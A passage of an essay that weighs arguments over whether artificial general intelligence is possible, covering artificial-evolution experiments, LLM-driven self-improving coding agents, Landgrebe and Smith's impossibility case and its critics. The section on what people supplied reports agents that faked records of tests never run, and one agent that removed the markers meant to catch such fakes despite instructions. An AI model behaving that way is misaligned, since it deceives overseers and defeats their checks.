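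An early attempt was Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray created around 1990. Its programs competed for memory and processor time, and Ray set them no task. He started with a self-copying program of 80 instructions. Parasites of only 45 instructions soon appeared and reproduced by using their neighbours' copying code. Hosts that resisted the parasites then evolved, as did programs that exploited the parasites. Ray had designed none of these. But the major innovations came early, and evolution in Tierra later produced mostly small variations on existing programs.

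In the late 1990s Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and colleagues measured this levelling-off in two other artificial worlds. They counted how many new types appeared and how long each lasted, then compared the results with a version of each world in which selection had no effect, to exclude types that survived by chance. They applied a similar measure to families of animals in the fossil record. Lasting novelty kept growing in the fossil record but not in the artificial worlds.

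In 2001 Alastair Channon reported that his own artificial world, Geb, had passed a version of this test. Its creatures had simple neural networks and competed on a grid. Passing the test showed that new adaptations kept accumulating for as long as he measured them, but the creatures remained far less clever than insects.

The levelling-off may have occurred because the worlds were too small, the runs too short, or the rules too simple to offer many new ways to survive and reproduce. In Avida, a program that has mastered all nine functions can gain only speed. Roli and colleagues, who deny that any algorithm can achieve truly open-ended evolution, would say that better rules could not solve the problem. The experiments cannot establish that, because they cover only the worlds built so far, but they do give reason to doubt that competition among simulated creatures is enough to produce intelligence.

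### Evolution with a language model

Random changes to a program usually make it worse. Newer systems avoid much of this wasted effort by using a language model to suggest changes. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, built by Google DeepMind. A user supplies a program that works, however badly, and a second program that scores attempts to improve it. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its collection and gives it to a language model, along with other promising attempts and their scores. The model rewrites part of the code, the scoring program tests the result, and the best versions join the collection for further changes.

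AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and Novikov and colleagues say nobody had improved on it in this setting for 56 years. They also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. Google used it to improve the scheduling of work in its data centres and to speed up the training of the language models that AlphaEvolve relied on.

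Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, also from 2025, describes a similar process applied to a coding agent, which is a language model together with software that lets it read files, edit them and run tests. The agent rewrites that software, and the system tests the new version on programming problems. The language model stays the same.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) explains how the system chooses which agent to modify next. An agent that solves a share s of its test problems and already has c children is chosen with a probability proportional to

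1 / [(1 + c)(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5)))]

If neither has children, an agent that solves 50 per cent of the problems is about ten times as likely to be picked as a parent as one that solves 20 per cent. Once the stronger agent has nine or ten children and the weaker still has none, the two are about equally likely to be picked. Weaker agents therefore become parents too, and some were ancestors of the best agents. The changes are far from random, because a language model usually reads the record of a problem that the parent failed to solve and proposes a general improvement.

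On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements included better tools for editing files and a step that compared several solutions before choosing one. They also helped when the developers switched the agent to a different language model. The system did worse when the developers stopped the agents from improving the part that makes the modifications, or kept only the latest version instead of a collection of versions.

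Several groups have since developed this idea further. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that decides what an agent should improve, and they designed it for programming. The agents in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) can also rewrite that procedure.

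Zhang and colleagues tested hyperagents on other kinds of task. In one, the agent read a research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. The median score rose from 0 to 71 per cent, but the first agent scored 0 only because it didn't give its answers in the required form, and tossing a coin would have scored about 50 per cent. In another task, the agent wrote scoring functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. It practised writing functions for walking forwards, and the researchers then asked it for one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The score on this task rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 that came from rewarding height directly.

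The improvement procedures that hyperagents developed on these tasks also helped them produce better agents for a new task, grading solutions to math problems. This suggests that some of what they had learned about improving agents was general. But Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown unlimited or accelerating improvement. The language models, tasks and scoring methods stayed fixed throughout, and the rule for choosing parent agents also stayed fixed in the main experiments.

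### What did people supply?

In all these systems, people decided what counted as success. Critics can argue that this was the hard part. AlphaEvolve works only on problems for which a computer can score the answers, a limitation that Novikov and colleagues acknowledge. Even on such problems, experts who used AlphaEvolve worked for many months to find the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026).

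A system may also raise its score without doing what people wanted. The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine noticed that agents sometimes produced fake records of tests they had never run. They added a score for avoiding such fakes, based on special markers in the records. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although it had been instructed not to.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, found a milder form of the same problem in 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. They took some of the programs that had done well on public tests from programming contests and scored them again on hidden tests. For two of the four systems, the apparent improvements did not carry over on at least 30 per cent of the problems. A score that people can calculate is only a substitute for what they want, and nobody has a substitute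 for general intelligence that is known to be good enough.

The language model contributes even more. It has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and code, so its suggestions draw on what intelligent people have already worked out. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve does better with better language models, and that it needs only thousands of suggestions, whereas FunSearch, an earlier system with a smaller model, needed millions. This is an example of the reduction in computation that Shulman and Bostrom hoped a directed search would bring. But the total computation includes training the model, and the people who wrote its training data owed their intelligence to evolution.

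It is unclear how much the evolutionary part adds. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30 per cent of the lines of code added during a run were exact copies of lines the system had deleted earlier. The most common change was to adjust a number rather than introduce a new method. The best program was typically only four to six steps away from the one the user had supplied, and most of the other attempts contributed nothing to it. They also cite Gideoni and colleagues, who found that simple methods can do as well as elaborate evolutionary ones.

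These systems are therefore poor evidence that blind evolution in a computer would produce intelligence. They better support the more modest claim that programmers, like dog breeders, can use selection to get results they could not have designed directly. Chalmers can welcome this, since engineers use foresight when they supply a score and a well-trained source of suggestions. But a system that starts with a language model already has much of the ability whose origin the evolution argument was supposed to explain. Tierra's programs, by contrast, started with only the ability to copy themselves, and none of their descendants learned to do much more than survive in Tierra.

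## Does machine intelligence need either route?

Engineers built today's language models by applying a general learning procedure to an enormous amount of text, without copying a brain or rerunning evolution. In 2010, Chalmers included machine learning and direct programming among the possible routes to AI, so AGI might still be possible even if nobody could emulate a brain or evolve a mind. To rule out AGI, Landgrebe and Smith need their premise A2, that engineers can match human intelligence only by emulating the human neurocognitive system in software.

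### Must an intelligent machine copy the brain?

In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith argued that human intelligence requires the whole system to work, since even a partial disturbance, such as intoxication, impairs it. If they are right, a partial copy would not be enough.

This is good evidence that human brains depend on many parts working together, but we can learn little from it about other designs. A petrol car with a faulty spark plug runs badly, but electric cars run without spark plugs.

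Rapaport objects that AI researchers are trying to reproduce cognition, not brains. He says many of them want a machine that gets the same results as a person, by whatever method.

He also finds support in Landgrebe and Smith's own description of AI as the modelling of the *functions* of the brain, which allows for something other than a brain to perform them. He thinks they move from "brain" to "neurocognitive system" to "intelligence" as if these were the same thing. Whether intelligence requires a brain is one of the questions AI research is supposed to answer. He compares them to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

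Rapaport is right that A2 needs a defence, but he only points out that there might be another route to machine intelligence and doesn't provide one. Landgrebe and Smith also have an argument that, if it worked, would rule out every route.

### Coping with a world nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith set out this argument in 2021. In outline:

1. An intelligent machine must be able to act in an open environment, such as a city street.
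2. Complex systems, both living and non-living, shape every such environment.
3. To build a machine that copes with an environment, engineers need a mathematical model of it, which they either write themselves or obtain by training a program on data.
4. Neither method gives an adequate model of interacting complex systems.
5. So nobody can build an intelligent machine.

They exclude assembly-line robots and airport trains, which work in closed surroundings. They also accept that a missile-defence system can work, because incoming missiles follow Newton's laws, but they think a busy street has no such regularity.

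In 2026 they gave the point about training data a more formal statement. Training a program means reducing its average error on n examples:

average error = (1/n) × (error on example 1 + … + error on example n)

A low average error on the examples predicts good performance only if future cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith say that non-ergodic processes never meet this condition.

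They illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player wins about as often as he loses, so his money changes by a factor of about

√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95

per round. After 100 rounds, a crowd that started with £1 each would have an expected average of about £131, while the typical player would have about half a penny.

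The gamble is non-ergodic, but its odds never change, so a program that recorded a few hundred rounds could learn both multipliers and work out that most players will be ruined. Non-ergodicity is therefore a different problem from a changing distribution. Landgrebe and Smith say that such a simple example does not generalise to real complex systems, and new kinds of event can certainly occur in a street. When they do, the program's designers lose their mathematical guarantee that it will perform well, but it may still perform well.

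People have no such guarantee either. Jonathan Simon builds his reply on this in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, where he turns the argument into one about brains:

1. No computer can adequately model certain complex systems.
2. People cope.
3. If our brains were computers, we could cope only by adequately modelling some of those systems.
4. So our brains are not computers.

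Simon thinks "cope" has two meanings here. If it means doing as well as we would with adequate models of the weather, the stock market and other people, we don't cope. We pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella because we can't reliably predict the weather. Most investors fail to beat the market, and even the winners of elections are generally muddling through.

Simon sees no reason to accept the third premise if "cope" means only getting by as well as people do. People often handle difficult situations by following rules of thumb, and a computer can follow those too. People also arrange their surroundings so that they have less to work out. At a traffic light, for example, a driver doesn't need to predict what every other driver at the junction intends to do.

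One of Simon's examples, the governor on a steam engine, also counts against the third step of the 2021 argument. When the engine speeds up, a pair of spinning balls swings outwards and partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens. The governor handles only one kind of disturbance, a change in load, but it keeps the speed roughly steady without predicting that change or being given a model of what might cause it.

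Landgrebe and Smith agreed that this version of the argument was flawed but said the flaw was Simon's, not theirs. But coping is central to their own definition of AGI, as quoted in *Your Book Review* (2023), a review of their first edition. If people cope imperfectly, an AGI would only have to cope about as well.

They add in the 2026 paper that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment. That is true, but a real brain is not one either.

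Simon sets bodily coping aside and defends only the claim that *intellectual* coping may be computable, but several of Landgrebe and Smith's best examples, including driving and insect behaviour, are bodily. He also appeals to a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. Landgrebe and Smith fairly respond that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right network, applies only to a bounded range of inputs, and assumes the function stays the same. We can learn whether training works well enough in practice only by testing the machines.

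### Conversation, traffic and ants

In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith wrote that a program able to converse over a longer period with the spontaneity of a human being was an unreachable goal. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published a controlled Turing test. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a program for five minutes, then decided which was the person. When the researchers instructed the language model GPT-4.5 to play a particular sort of young person, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the real human. Without those instructions the figure was 36 per cent. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time.

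Landgrebe and Smith had in mind conversations longer than five minutes of small talk, and another experiment from 2025 gives them some support. Philippe Laban and colleagues took tasks that language models did well when given all the instructions at once, and revealed the instructions over several messages instead. Performance fell by an average of 39 per cent. The models tended to guess too early what the user wanted and then stick to the guess. People do this too, but a competent human assistant usually recovers when the next message arrives. So the prediction has failed for short conversations, but the models of early 2025 were still weak in long ones.

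Driving provides a clearer test because Landgrebe and Smith made a claim about a specific place. In 2021 they said that nobody could collect adequate training data for the conditions a self-driving car would face in the dense traffic of downtown San Francisco. Waymo now carries paying passengers there in driverless cars. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared crashes over 56.7 million miles of Waymo's driverless travel, in San Francisco and three other areas, with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

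Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, and comparisons with human drivers depend on estimates of the crashes that people never report. But serious crashes are less likely to go unreported, and the difference is large. The four areas also have little snow, so the study does not cover Landgrebe and Smith's other example, the mountain passes around Lake Tahoe.

The cars do sometimes fail in the way the critics expected. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but many sent confirmation requests to remote staff, and the requests piled up. Cars stood still at junctions until the company suspended the service, while human drivers mostly found their way through. The outage exposed a weakness that millions of ordinary miles had not, and people had to step in. But the cars stopped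 rather than crashing, and Waymo could change the software afterwards. Landgrebe and Smith correctly predicted that surprises would keep occurring, but they were wrong if they thought this would prevent cars from driving safely in the city.

Their claim about insects has held up better. The standard they took from Rodney Brooks requires a machine to look after itself as ants or termites do when they colonise a house. No robot finds its own food, repairs its own body and reproduces in the wild.

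Robots have made progress on a less demanding version of the task. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated robots that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not been trained in. They were slow and often made mistakes. Later that year, researchers competed to make a simulated robot do 50 household chores, such as putting away shopping. Most adults could do nearly all of these chores, but the winning entry scored 26 per cent, with partial credit for unfinished ones.

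Landgrebe and Smith's second edition adds material on abilities like these. In their 2026 paper, they argue that "practical intelligence" operates below the level of consciousness and supports the rest of our thinking, and that no machine could acquire it because nobody could ever supply suitable training data. But engineers can record someone folding a shirt with a pair of robot arms, even if that person finds it hard to explain how, and they already train robots on such recordings. Collecting data this way is expensive, which may partly explain why robots lag behind chatbots.

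That lag is a problem for another part of the 2021 argument. Landgrebe and Smith reasoned that if engineers cannot build the intelligence of an ant, they cannot build the higher intelligence of a mammal or a person either. This assumes that machines must acquire abilities in the order evolution produced them, which so far they have not. Programs wrote passable essays before robots could reliably clear a table. A machine might therefore match people at most intellectual work and still be worse than an insect at looking after itself.

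### Are high scores evidence of intelligence?

The second edition appeared when millions of people were already using chatbots, but Landgrebe and Smith kept a chapter called "Why machines will not master human language". They regard mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI, so they can't accept that a language model has mastered it without accepting that the model is AGI. They think such a model calculates the most likely continuation of a text and knows nothing about what the text describes. They count it as narrow AI with an unusually large repertoire, because they think it can respond only to prompts related to its training material.

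Their 2026 paper answers the argument that rising test scores prove otherwise. One such test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models scored nearly 80 per cent. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after examining 138 problems that a strong model often failed and finding serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. The company also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

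Landgrebe and Smith treat both findings as reasons to distrust high scores. Remembered solutions do inflate a model's score, but many of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct answers, which lowers it.

Their other examples include models that could fill in wrong answers that experimenters had hidden from multiple-choice questions, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. They also describe a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and where some companies privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that once developers aim at a score, the score stops measuring what it was meant to measure, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

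They acknowledge that bad tests do not prove their thesis, and that models continue to improve, though more modestly, on tests designed to prevent memorisation. When SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming problems, appeared in September 2025, the leading models solved about 23 per cent of it. Five months later OpenAI reported 57 per cent for a newer model on the public part of the set, although with different software around the model. Memorisation may account for some of that increase, because those problems come from public code.

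Leaked answers are a less likely explanation for the results at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Mathematicians had chosen the problems for that year's contest and kept them secret beforehand. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a mathematics problem has fixed rules, unlike a conversation or a street. That distinction would be fair, but they would have to give up the suggestion that high scores come mainly from leaked answers.

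The two sides also mean different things by "intelligence". Chalmers judges it by behaviour alone. Rapaport asks how much of cognition, including perception, reasoning and language, a computer can carry out. Landgrebe and Smith divide human intelligence into two kinds. *Your Book Review* explains that "primal" intelligence, which other animals share, lets a creature adapt to new situations. "Objectifying" intelligence lets people stand back from their surroundings and think of themselves and other things as objects with their own properties. It makes planning and abstract thought possible.

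In 2026 they define intelligence more briefly, as responding adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". They also like the philosopher Max Scheler's definition, by which an animal behaves intelligently when it suddenly, without trial and error, does something appropriate in a situation new to it and its species. By this standard, a program that beats every human at Go is more capable than humans but not intelligent.

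Scheler's definition identifies something important, and an experimenter could test for it, as Betty the crow's keepers did when she bent a wire into a hook. But much of what people achieve takes years of preparation and plenty of trial and error. A surgeon handling an unexpected bleed draws on hundreds of earlier operations. If preparation disqualifies a machine from counting as intelligent, it should disqualify the surgeon too. A machine could also handle nearly all the problems people handle at work, and so count as an AGI on Landgrebe and Smith's own definition, while rarely doing anything Scheler would call intelligent.

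Landgrebe and Smith make a falsifiable prediction. They expect tests to show that machines cannot cope with sequences of words or symbols absent from their training material, provided that testers keep renewing the tests, hide them during training and prevent developers from optimising for them.

Taken literally, the prediction has already failed. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of 20 words, and although only a small fraction make sense, most long passages that people type have never occurred before. Landgrebe and Smith themselves argue that nobody could collect enough training data for conversation, because after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy. Nearly every long conversation with a chatbot is therefore new to it, yet chatbots usually reply sensibly.

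They presumably mean situations that are new in some deeper way. As evidence, they cite a 2025 paper by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, who gave language models puzzles of increasing size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 discs need 1,023. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy collapsed on large ones, even when the researchers gave them the method.

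That was a real failure, but an odd example of failing at something new, since the rules were the same at every size. Most people would also make a mistake if they wrote out a thousand moves by hand. Critics of the experiment pointed out that some of its river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that models could write a short program that solved the Tower of Hanoi.

Landgrebe and Smith's claim is properly testable only if they say in advance which situations count as new. Otherwise they could describe every success as a case the training data had covered and every failure as a new one. They are also confident that nobody can design a test of reliability under changing conditions that developers will not learn to exploit. If they are right, nobody can run the tests that they predict machines will fail, so no result could count against their claim.

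### A proof about learning from examples

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make a more precise claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they assume for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation. They say they have proved that learning from examples to behave like a person is still intractable, meaning the time and data needed grow so fast with the complexity of the situations that no realistic computer could manage it.

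They imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia, who can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. She can collect as many examples as she has time for, and the examples contain no errors. Each one pairs a situation s, described by a string of up to n zeros and ones, with something a person might do in it. B is the set of all the behaviours on offer, and Bₛ is the set of those a person might show in situation s. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, for which

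probability that A's response to s is in Bₛ ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n³. If only one of two possible behaviours is human-like and n is 10, a margin of 1/n³ means the program has to be right just 50.1 per cent of the time. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to succeed on every attempt, provided her chance of success is not negligible.

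The proof works by contradiction:

1. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable. The solver gets examples of strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program gives every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to say which.
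2. Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast method for learning human-like behaviour.
3. Someone could give her method the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", run it several times, and test the resulting programs on new examples.
4. If one of them did clearly better than guessing, the perfect program would have to exist. If none did, it almost certainly would not.
5. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible if, as most computer scientists believe, problems of this class have no fast solution.

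Van Rooij's team conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy". It may look human in casual use, but careful testing will show that it goes wrong in an enormous number of situations.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects to the third step. Dr Ingenia's method was supposed to learn how *people* behave, but the strings and labels in Hirahara's problem can follow almost any pattern, including ones unlike any human behaviour. A method could fail on those patterns and still learn how people behave. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern of this very general kind, which computer scientists already accepted.

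Guerzhoy shows that the argument, if sound, would also rule out things that programs can already learn to do. It doesn't depend on the examples being about human behaviour, so one could replace them with photographs and the names of the objects in them. The same steps would then show that no program could learn to label the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection, though programs have labelled them well since 2012. The argument would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones, which is trivial.

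The photographs are learnable because they have structure and engineers chose networks suited to it. The successful programs looked for the same small patterns, such as edges, in every part of an image. Researchers call such a built-in preference an inductive bias. Human behaviour has structure too. Chess players make legal moves, and people mostly speak in grammatical sentences. Children presumably have inductive biases too, since they learn to behave like the people around them from far fewer examples than a language model needs.

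A defender might answer that some human behaviour is as hard to learn as Hirahara's strings. For example, a person with pen and paper can encrypt messages using a secret key, and nobody who sees only the original and coded versions could learn to predict the next coded message. Guerzhoy agrees, but he thinks this is hard only because the examples leave out the key. Another person without the key would do no better, so the case doesn't reveal a human ability that machines lack.

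The theorem's low pass mark also makes it hard to apply to existing systems. Language models predict the next word of a human text far more often than random guessing would. Van Rooij and colleagues can reply that this success will not extend to situations of real-life complexity, but their result describes how the difficulty grows as n increases and does not establish the size at which a particular system will begin to fail.

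Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that machines can learn human behaviour. He thinks a valid proof either way would need a precise mathematical definition of how people behave. If Landgrebe and Smith are right that mathematics cannot capture human behaviour, nobody can supply that definition, so nobody can give such a proof that machines cannot learn it.
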